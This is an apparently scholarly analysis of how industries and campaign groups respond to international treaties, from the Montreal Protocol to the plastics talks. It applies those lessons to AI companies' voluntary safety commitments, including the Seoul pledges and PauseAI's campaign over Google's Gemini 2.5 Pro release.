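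ICC suspects have also done well in politics outside Kenya. Hillebrecht (2020), in *International Criminal Accountability and the Domestic Politics of Resistance*, notes that five of the 32 people the court had indicted later ran for high office, and all five won. These wins don't show that indictments win elections, because a suspect who expects to lose has little reason to run. The selection problem therefore affects the evidence for backlash as well as for compliance.

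Kenyatta and Ruto faced possible imprisonment, a far greater personal threat than any AI commitment poses to a chief executive. But rival developers might also cooperate if a treaty threatened them all about equally.

### Survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment on international commitments, everyone reads about the same policy, but a random half also learn that it would break an international agreement. If support for the policy then differs between the two halves by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the extra information.

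In 2014, Chaudoin published an experiment on American attitudes to trade policy. Learning that a policy would break a trade agreement affected people without strong views on trade much more than people with strong views on either side. Dancy and colleagues mention another 2014 experiment, in which Adam Chilton found that people who knew about human rights commitments were less supportive of solitary confinement.

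Which voters change their minds matters as much as how many do. Suppose that 60% of voters have no strong view about testing AI models, and that reading a single sentence about a treaty persuades a tenth of them to support a testing law. Support would rise by six points, a respectable effect for so little information. But the people who lobby legislators, give money and organise campaigns mostly belong to the other 40%, whose views haven't changed. The treaty could still influence a government that fears losing undecided voters, as in Dai's model, but it would do much less to increase organised pressure.

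Such experiments also usually leave out the opponents' reply. Kenyan opinion seems to have held steady until two skilled politicians started campaigning against the court. An experiment on AI could account for the opponents' reply by dividing people into four groups, as in this example with invented results.

| What people read | Support for a testing law |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50% |
| The law would carry out an international commitment | 58% |
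| Developers say that the law would help China | 44% |
| Both | 46% |

Here the commitment adds eight points when nobody argues back, but only two when industry does. An experiment that left out industry's counterargument would overstate the commitment's value in a real campaign.

### Measuring effort on both sides

Even the four-group experiment would measure only opinion, not organised pressure. A proper test of the contest model needs data on both sides' activity as well as on compliance.

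Few governments publish comparable records of who lobbied them, so cross-national studies often count organisations instead. A count gives a campaign with two employees the same weight as a national trade association. It also does not show when an existing group doubles its budget in response to a treaty. The largest AI companies would probably respond this way, since they already have lobbyists.

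The United States has better data, because lobbyists there must file quarterly reports that name the issues and bills they worked on. Suppose a new treaty covers only models above a computing-power threshold. After governments publish the text, frontier developers' reports on AI safety rise from 10 a quarter to 25, while those of smaller AI firms, which the treaty doesn't cover, rise from 8 to 14. If frontier developers' reports would also have risen by six without the treaty, the treaty accounts for the other nine. Researchers could make a similar comparison between safety organisations that work on the risks in the treaty and those that work on other AI issues.

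This would come closer to meeting the third test of attribution than any of the cross-national studies. But smaller firms might also lobby if they expected governments to lower the threshold, which would make the estimate too low. The reports also give a lobbyist's total spending for each client, not the spending on each bill, and they leave out much of what companies do to influence policy, such as advertising and helping to write technical standards.

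## What happened when other treaties met powerful industries

Lobbying reports can show that a company spent more on politics after a treaty, but not why a company would change sides halfway through the negotiations, as DuPont did over the ozone layer. For that we need the histories of individual treaties. Each treaty below affected an industry that had the money to fight it. Several industries did, but one helped design the inspections of its own factories.

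### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam insulation, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's money in the air* (1997).

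Smith (1998) reports that DuPont led industry opposition to controls from 1975 to 1986, set up a group for that purpose, and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, adds that the company suspended research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president, because it expected no political pressure. Between 1986 and 1988, according to Smith, DuPont lobbied governments to conclude a binding international agreement quickly.

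Two things had changed. In May 1985 *Nature* published the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, so American controls looked likely whatever other countries did. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that it saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Unlike international rules, rules for America alone would have let foreign producers undercut it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that international rules also offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable.

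Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and dozens of countries signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, as the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) recounts. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the talks were contentious and that controversy broke out late within Reagan's administration. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The Senate still approved the protocol unanimously later that month, and ten days after the vote DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

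DuPont therefore supported a limited treaty before it accepted a full phase-out of CFCs. The original protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. Governments later revised the protocol to bring the phase-out in rich countries forward to 1996.

The protocol also required members to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later exports to them. A producer that moved to a non-member country to escape the rules would lose its customers in member states. Countries that imported CFCs had to join if they wanted to keep buying them from members.

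These penalties did not guarantee success for every chemical the protocol covered. Methyl bromide is an ozone-depleting pesticide that American farmers used to sterilise soil for strawberries and tomatoes. Its substitutes were less attractive, and the United States pushed for exemptions to protect its growers' market share. A country that wanted to keep using a CFC had to show that society needed it, while exemptions for methyl bromide also depended on market conditions for the individual users. The methyl bromide phase-out took years longer than planned. The treaty and its trade penalties were the same for CFCs and methyl bromide, so the difference is fairly good evidence that substitutes mattered.

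### Kyoto in the United States

Smith compares DuPont's early opposition with the behaviour of several oil companies towards climate change in the 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. *U.S. Business and Global Treaties* (Cavanagh, 2004) names the leading opponents as the industry-funded Global Climate Coalition, the US Chamber of Commerce, Exxon-Mobil and the United Mine Workers.

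The US Senate held its decisive vote on the Kyoto Protocol in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the treaty, when it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Opponents then spent about $13 million on advertisements in the months before the final talks. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. By then American emissions were about 13% above their 1990 level, so compliance would have meant cutting them by nearly 18% within about a decade.

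Cavanagh concludes that Bush yielded to pressure from oil, coal and electricity companies. This is plausible for the 2001 decision, when Bush could have tried to renegotiate the treaty. It is less convincing for the Senate vote, because senators who wanted strong climate policy also voted for the resolution, and many of them would probably have objected to exempting China even without lobbying.

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the difference between the two protocols by their perceived costs and benefits to the United States. Magraw (2008) objects that the comparison understates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more governments would have to do about it. Both points also help explain what industry did. A handful of chemical companies made CFCs and could make the replacements. Coal and oil companies had no similar replacement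 to sell, and their customers included almost every other industry.

Opposition later weakened. BP, Shell, Ford and DuPont had all left the Global Climate Coalition by 2000, and it closed in 2002. But these departures came too late to help the Kyoto Protocol in the United States. The remaining opponents also changed their arguments. ICIJ's *The Global Climate Change Lobby* reports that before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, lobbyists mostly accepted that climate change was a problem and concentrated on slowing or easing national commitments. Businesses that wanted stronger policy were barely heard.

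### Why Canada ratified Kyoto, and what followed

Canadian business fought Kyoto just as hard but lost the ratification vote. Macdonald, in *The business campaign to prevent Kyoto ratification*, calls the campaign the largest effort business had yet made to influence Canada's federal environmental policy.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. For years governments relied on subsidies and voluntary action, which business largely accepted. In July 2001 negotiators agreed that countries could count carbon stored in trees and soils, and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien said this opened the way to ratification. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce called for a delay that September. In May 2002 the government first proposed binding measures, including a requirement that companies hold a permit for each tonne they emitted. By October, 32 organisations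 had joined a coalition that advertised on television and demanded a "Made in Canada" plan instead. A manufacturers' association warned of 450,000 lost jobs. Alberta, the main oil-producing province, spent about C$1.5 million on its own advertisements.

This campaign passes the three tests of attribution unusually well. It followed the decision to ratify, it named Kyoto as its target, and business had responded much more mildly to the vaguer UN climate convention, which Canada ratified in 1992. Macdonald argues that the severity of the threat explains the change better than corporate culture does, because moderate oil companies such as Shell joined the hard-liners once the threat became specific.

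Yet the coalition also complained that the commitment was not specific enough. Oil producers feared "unassigned liability", that the government might later make them responsible for cuts it had not yet allocated to anyone. Goldstein and Martin expect vagueness to keep firms quiet because firms can't tell whether a rule will affect them. The oil producers knew that Kyoto would affect them and were unsure only of how much they would lose. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, and a treaty that left the cost of compliance open might alarm them more than one with a known limit.

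Macdonald gives two main reasons for the campaign's failure. First, it did not persuade the public. The government's pollster found that support for ratification stayed at about 78%. Churches, doctors and trade unions, including one for energy workers, supported ratification, and business had almost no allies outside its own ranks. In the United States, by contrast, the mine workers had joined the opposition. Second, Chrétien wanted Kyoto as part of his legacy. His office took over the policy from the departments that usually ran it and sidelined the provinces that opposed ratification. He also did not need a two-thirds Senate vote, as a US president would, because the federal government could ratify on its own authority. The House of Commons vote on 10 December 2002 gave it political backing.

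Business still won concessions. Eight days after the vote, the minister of natural resources promised that the government would pay any cost to industry above C$15 a tonne, and that the oil and gas sector would not have to cut emissions more than 15% below its projected level for 2010. The government's plan assigned 55 million tonnes of cuts to large emitters, so at C$15 a tonne they would pay at most C$825 million a year.

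Canada's emissions kept rising after it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. A Conservative government that opposed Kyoto took office in 2006 without a majority, so the opposition parties were able to pass a law in 2007 that required it to publish a plan for meeting the Kyoto target. The plan openly fell short, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued. The Federal Court held in 2008 that policing compliance was a matter for Parliament, and the group lost its appeal. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011, when its emissions were about 17% above their 1990 level.

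A compliance group had used both the legislature and the courts, much as Simmons's theory predicts, but still failed. A study that ended with the December 2002 vote would have recorded a clear defeat for industry. It is harder to say how much industry contributed to the later failure, because the change of government and the absence of the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, also mattered.

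### Inspectors in chemical and pharmaceutical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons. An international organisation enforces the ban partly by inspecting civilian plants whose products could help a weapons programme. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the treaty even though it exposed chemical companies to foreign inspections. The association advised the negotiators for years and helped to test inspection methods at working plants. It then lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the minimum.

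The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the burden that inspections place on companies. Routine inspections last no more than 24 hours at many commercial plants, and no more than 96 hours at plants with certain more dangerous chemicals. Most companies covered by the convention only have to file declarations. Under a procedure called managed access, a plant can cover equipment or remove sensitive papers if it shows by other means that it is complying. Industry's practical advice was valuable here because a diplomat wouldn't necessarily know which valve or temperature reading would reveal a trade secret.

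Staying out of the convention would also have cost the United States trade, because members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-member countries three years after it took effect. The association estimated that American companies could have lost up to $600 million a year in sales. Supporting the treaty cost these companies little, since they did not make chemical weapons and their ordinary business stayed legal. The treaty also reassured the public that they had nothing to hide.

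Even with industry support, the convention has had problems with inspections and compliance. The American law that implements it allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the United States does not allow inspectors to take samples out of the country. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. But by July 2023 the member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

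The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit international visitors to them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represents large drug companies, criticised the plan, especially the routine visits to plants not suspected of violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed.

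Drug companies had a stronger case about trade secrets than chemical companies did. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and an inspector who took a few cells could grow as many as a competitor needed. Inspections also offer less certainty about biological weapons, because a country can grow them from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, whereas chemical weapons for a war require tonnes of material. Chemical companies stood to lose exports if their country stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty, but drug companies faced no comparable loss.

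But the pharmaceutical industry did not defeat the protocol by itself. American officials said that the draft would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. They worried about exposing their own defences against biological attack. About six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which tested how easily someone could build a small germ factory from equipment sold on the open market.

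Two comparisons suggest that these government concerns mattered a great deal. European governments were willing to continue with the draft, although several of their countries also had large drug companies. And Cavanagh lists other agreements that the Bush administration opposed soon after taking office, including the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which posed little threat to American industry. The drug companies' criticism probably made the protocol easier to reject, but the administration may well have rejected it without that criticism.

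### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It commits governments to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising. In 2001, during the negotiations, three of the largest tobacco companies published voluntary marketing standards, hoping to reduce the demand for a treaty.

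Article 5.3 of the convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under the members' 2008 guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and do so openly. They should also refuse partnerships with the industry and not accept its voluntary codes as a substitute for law.

In the lottery contest from earlier, this amounts to making the opponents' money less effective. Suppose supporters have $1 million at stake and opponents have $10 million, so supporters win about 9% of the time. If each dollar the opponents spend now buys half as many tickets, the supporters' chance rises to about 17%, even though they are no richer or more committed.

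Campaign groups also grew around the treaty. The Framework Convention Alliance formed in 1999, as governments prepared to negotiate, and came to include hundreds of organisations from more than 100 countries. Its name shows that it organised because of the treaty. Some of its members would have campaigned against smoking anyway, but the treaty gave them a common programme and annual or biennial meetings to prepare for. Campaigners now also use Article 5.3 as the basis for an index that scores governments on how well they resist industry interference. The index provides the kind of information about compliance that Dai's theory requires.

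The industry responded with legal action. In 2010 Philip Morris brought an international arbitration claim against Uruguay, which required health warnings on 80% of the front and back of cigarette packets and allowed only one version of each brand. The company's annual revenue was larger than Uruguay's whole economy. It brought the claim under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, using one international commitment to attack measures that carried out another. Uruguay won in 2016, and an American charity paid some of its legal costs. The tribunal treated the tobacco convention as evidence that the measures were reasonable, and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

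Philip Morris also challenged Australia's law on plain packaging. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 because the company had reorganised its business to gain the protection of an investment treaty when a dispute was already foreseeable. But even a failed lawsuit can delay similar laws in other countries. New Zealand had said in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law before bringing plain packaging into force.

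The convention now has more than 180 parties, but the United States has signed without ratifying, and compliance varies widely. China is a party, but its government owns the world's largest cigarette maker, which makes it hard to keep the industry out of government.

Tobacco campaigners also had advantages that not every treaty campaign has. American lawsuits in the 1990s had forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, some of which showed how they had tried to mislead the public. Tobacco kills many of the people who use it as intended. Health ministries could write smoking bans without advice from cigarette companies.

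### The plastics talks

Governments began negotiating a plastics treaty in 2022 without a rule like Article 5.3. At the session in Geneva in August 2025, the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL) counted at least 234 lobbyists for fossil fuel and chemical companies, up from 221 at the previous session. The combined delegations of the EU and its 27 member states had 233 people. According to CIEL's *Industry Presence Threatens Plastics Treaty Integrity at INC-5.2* (2025), 19 of the lobbyists belonged to national delegations, including six in Egypt's and four in Kazakhstan's.

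The count may be too low, because it relied on participants to disclose their connections. But it also used a broad definition, which included people from think tanks and non-profits that had lobbied for the industry, and it assumed that everyone attending was trying to influence the talks. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), more than 2,600 delegates attended the session, so the lobbyists were about 9% of them. These figures measure attendance, and some of the lobbyists who attended may have had no effect on the talks.

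The Geneva session ended without a treaty. The hardest disputes were over who should pay and whether the treaty should limit plastic production. Delegates had also never agreed on when they could vote if consensus failed, so a small group of countries could hold up a text that most others supported. Oil-producing states have their own reasons to oppose production limits, since almost all plastic is made from fossil fuels. This makes it hard to attribute the deadlock to lobbyists, because Saudi Arabia would probably have opposed the limits even if no company had sent anyone to Geneva.

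Industry is also divided over plastics. Large consumer goods companies such as Nestlé, Unilever and PepsiCo belong to a coalition that wants common binding rules, partly because they prefer one set of requirements to many. But these companies buy plastic, and the companies that make it are much less willing to accept limits.

In late September 2026, the heads of national delegations held four days of informal talks on the plastics treaty in Bangkok. Greenpeace complained that the organisers had excluded civil society observers and the media, as Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reported. Closed meetings don't necessarily reduce industry's influence, because lobbyists who belong to a national delegation can still advise it. The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, said afterwards that a deal was possible in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic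 treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

The latest draft, Cordano's revised text, excludes hydrocarbons and the production of basic plastic polymers from the treaty. It is an informal guide for the negotiators, and some of the wording is still in brackets because governments have not agreed on it. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* points out that the draft also lacks a separate article on harmful chemicals, though it includes a possible new fund to help countries comply. Other critics told reporters that it resembled an American and Saudi wish list (SEJ, *New Plastics Treaty Doc ‘Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis’*, 2026). Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March. If governments adopt this version, plastics producers can probably accept the treaty, because it won't limit what they produce.

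### What separates the cases

| Treaty | Could producers keep or replace their business? | Were companies divided? | Trade limits on outsiders | Industry's part in the talks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by selling new chemicals | Partly | Yes | Opposed, then supported | CFC phase-out |
| Kyoto Protocol | Not easily, for coal and oil | Mostly after the US Senate vote | No | Mainly opposed | US stayed out; Canada withdrew |
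| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, ordinary business stayed legal | Little, and mostly in favour | Yes | Helped to design inspections | In force almost everywhere |
| Biological weapons protocol | Yes, but with a risk to trade secrets | Little in the US, and mostly critical | None comparable | Opposed routine visits | Abandoned |
| Tobacco convention | Not easily | Little | No | Governments restricted contact | In force; uneven compliance |
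| Plastics treaty | Only partly | Yes, buyers against makers | Undecided | Present as observers and in some delegations | No agreement by December 2026 |

The table has four possible explanations and only six cases. Even if each explanation had just two values, there would be 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The two clearest successes both combined trade penalties with industry support, so we can't tell from these cases whether either would have been enough alone. The support may even have made the penalties possible. A version of the selection problem also applies, because the table includes only famous treaties that governments at least began to negotiate. It leaves out any idea that an industry stopped before a government proposed it.

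Macdonald's distinction between a product and a by-product may be the best guide to how hard AI companies will fight. Pollution rules made Canadian companies manage their waste better, and most adapted. Kyoto threatened to reduce sales of oil and gas, and the companies fought it. A duty to test AI models or report incidents leaves the product on the market, so it resembles the chemical inspections. A cap on computing power limits the product itself and looks much more like Kyoto. DuPont could sell a different refrigerant, but it is unclear what an AI developer would sell instead of a more capable model.

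AI developers' public statements show that they are divided on regulation, but Canada's oil companies were divided too until the government proposed binding limits. Today's disagreements between developers are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if a strict treaty came close to ratification. The plastics talks also show that a split among companies helps a treaty less when its supporters are only customers of the firms that would bear the main cost.

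No AI commitment imposes trade penalties on countries that don't join. The obvious candidate is a ban on members selling advanced chips to non-members, because few companies can make these chips. Such a ban would give many governments a reason to join, but it would work less well against a country that can make its own chips. Chip makers would also have a new reason to oppose the treaty if they expected to lose large customers.

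Early involvement by industry could help with AI inspections as it did with chemical ones, because developers know which tests are practical and which would expose their methods. But the trade secret problem is closer to the biological case, since anyone who obtains a trained model's numerical parameters can copy it as easily as a rival could grow a stolen microbe. Managed access could be a partial answer, with inspectors querying a model on the developer's own computers without taking it away. That would protect the secret but would not reveal models the developer had chosen not to declare.

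Governments could not easily treat AI companies as they treat tobacco companies under Article 5.3, because they need AI companies' information and buy their products. They could still adopt parts of the approach, such as publishing records of meetings and refusing to accept a voluntary code in place of a law. The biological weapons protocol illustrates another problem, which excluding companies would not solve. A government that uses advanced models for intelligence or military work has its own secrets to protect, and might refuse inspections even if every developer had agreed to them.

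## Who has used AI commitments to demand compliance

AI campaigners have mostly had to work with voluntary pledges, whereas tobacco campaigners had a treaty to organise around. An early dispute concerned a promise four major developers made at the Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when its reporters asked the British science ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

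The reporters pass all three tests of attribution almost by definition. They acted after the Bletchley promise, they cited it, and without that promise they would have had no missing access to ask about. But they only asked a question, and the ministry answered by pointing to a newer promise. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, pressed much harder a year later.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

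On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a safety report. Google had signed the Seoul commitments ten months earlier. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, and three of its eight numbered paragraphs matter here:

- Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
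- Under paragraph VII, they tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

None of these paragraphs sets a publication deadline. The dates below come from TIME and PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

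| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says that safety tests are complete and that a report will follow the full launch |
| 9 April | Google does not answer when *Fortune* asks whether the UK institute has tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, which does not mention outside testers |
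| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document, which mentions outside testers but does not name them |
| 30 June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | Sixty parliamentarians publish an open letter; Google names some of its testers |

A model card describes a model and how its developer tested it. TIME notes that Google's longer document reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The public could use the model for 34 days before it could read this. Google explained that the first release was only an experiment, but this is hard to accept because the company had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days.

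It is less obvious that Google broke the commitments. Paragraph I is a weak basis for the charge, since Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the words "as appropriate" let Google decide when to involve outsiders. The text also defines a company's home government by the location of its headquarters. Google's is therefore the United States, so the British institute had no special claim to early access. PauseAI alleges only that Google violated the spirit of Paragraph I.

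Paragraph VIII is a better basis for PauseAI's argument, because Google would not say whether any government had tested the model even when a reporter asked directly. Google could reply that the paragraph sets no deadline or required level of detail for a company's explanation. PauseAI's argument is still stronger, because a promise to explain is worth little if a company can decline to do so for nearly five months.

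### The protest and the letter

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the June demonstration as the group's biggest yet, and PauseAI listed 100 people as planning to attend. The protesters wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three demands in August. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. The letter had 60 signatories at first and later 63. They came from more than ten parties and included a former defence secretary and the Bishop of Oxford, but only about a dozen sat in the 650-member House of Commons. Most of the others were in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In Dai's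 terms, the campaign had good information but little electoral leverage.

The campaign easily passes the first two tests of attribution because it followed the Seoul commitments and cited them by paragraph number. On the third, PauseAI would probably have protested against Google about something anyway, since its stated goal is a moratorium on frontier development. The Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, which seems to describe the same demonstration, mentions a two-man protest by the movement two years earlier, before the Seoul summit.

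Without the commitments, though, PauseAI would have lacked a demand that so many politicians could support. Asking a company to keep its word is much less controversial than asking it to stop its research, and few of the signatories would probably have signed a call for a moratorium. Simmons expects treaties to attract allies similarly. The commitments probably did more to widen PauseAI's coalition than to create it.

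They also don't explain why PauseAI chose Google. According to TIME, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Campaigners can quote the same pledge against any signatory, but British politicians have more influence over a company with a large office in Britain.

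OpenAI had a different defence when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that the model was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that sells several models can claim that some are exempt.

### Whether Google changed its conduct

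A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside groups had tested its models. Google also told TIME that these groups included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it gave the institute access only after releasing the model.

The campaign may deserve some credit for these answers. Google had declined to answer a similar question in April, and PauseAI found no testers' names in the technical reports that Google published between April and June. But a reporter was also asking, so the letter may have helped mainly by giving the press a reason to ask again. The answers also confirmed one of the campaigners' suspicions, that the British government's testers had not seen the model before the public did.

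Campaigners can claim less credit for the safety documents, because Google published the model card and its 17-page update two months before the protest. On 9 April Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the White House and under the G7's Hiroshima code. The model card appeared a week later, but Google had already said it would publish one, so Bankston's criticism in the press can at most have sped up its release.

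It is unclear whether the dispute changed how Google released later models. Even prompt and detailed reports would be ambiguous evidence, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025 and a California law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. Either alone could have made Google more open. A researcher could separate these influences by checking whether Google changed practices that PauseAI had complained about but the new rules did not cover, such as how it reported the dates of outside tests.

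PauseAI also had the larger aim of making future AI regulation easier to pass. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation. A broken promise can help this aim more than a kept one, since PauseAI would have had a weaker case for a law if Google had published everything on the first day.

### Who published the promised frameworks

Twenty companies have now made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that twelve had done so by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

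The timing suggests that the commitments had some effect. The deadline was in February 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, but many of the later companies probably wrote theirs because they had promised to. This counts as compliance, but it doesn't show that a compliance group caused it, since a company may just not want to attend a summit without a framework.

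At least one group, the watchdog The Midas Project, began monitoring companies because of the promise. Its tracker's name, "Seoul Commitment Tracker", is by itself good evidence for the second test. In February, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. A month later, METR (2025) counted Meta and xAI among the companies with a published framework. The findings are compatible because METR counted documents, while The Midas Project checked whether they contained what the companies had promised.

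In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. These standards are harsh for a young industry, and it may be fairer to compare companies with each other. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

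Vague wording is probably a bigger obstacle for compliance groups than low scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept its commitments. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards for a model that poses "severe" risks, a campaigner can argue that the safeguards are too weak but can't prove that the company broke its promise.

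It is also hard to hold one company to another's standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, in how often companies test their models, and in whether the possible responses to a dangerous model include deleting it or only pausing its development.

### Retreat from the promise to stop

Paragraph IV, the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, is a promise to stop when a model's risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral, but a panel of seven outside experts awarded the index's grades.

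Anthropic made the clearest change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did give a reason. But the change is difficult to reconcile with paragraph IV, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development.

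This change looks like a more serious departure from the Seoul commitments than a late model card, but it is harder to campaign against. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without its safety report. A campaigner who wanted to show that Anthropic had broken paragraph IV would need to prove that it had developed a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds, and Anthropic controls both the thresholds and most of the evidence. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic AI risks. That is a warning about the future rather than an accusation that Anthropic had broken a promise to the summit's two host governments.

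Legislatures may offer a better way to enforce the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a new reason to write vague frameworks, so the law could make the documents more enforceable but less informative.

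### The Hiroshima reports

Campaigners have also cited the G7's Hiroshima code, but they have had trouble establishing who promised what. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that companies have not signed the code, which contains 11 commitments, in the way they signed some national ones. Accounts of when Google accepted it therefore differ. Nolan gives October 2023, Bankston 2024 and PauseAI 2025. A company can more easily dismiss a complaint about a promise if its critics can't agree on when the company made it.

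The OECD's reporting framework should make it easier to demand compliance, because each company that submits a report gives specific answers under its own name, though these are only its own account of its risk management. The Future of Life Institute includes Hiroshima reporting among the 37 indicators in its index, which gives companies a small reputational reason to file a report, but not necessarily to act on what it says.

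Bankston and PauseAI relied on the code itself, not on Google's answers to the OECD. It is unclear whether anyone has used a specific answer to accuse a company of breaking its word.

### Employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for an international effort to manage the pace of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The letter shows that some people who build AI systems want governments to cooperate on restraining them. But the signatories sought a new commitment rather than compliance with an existing one, so the letter fails the second test of attribution for the Seoul commitments. They might have written the same letter if the Seoul summit had never happened.

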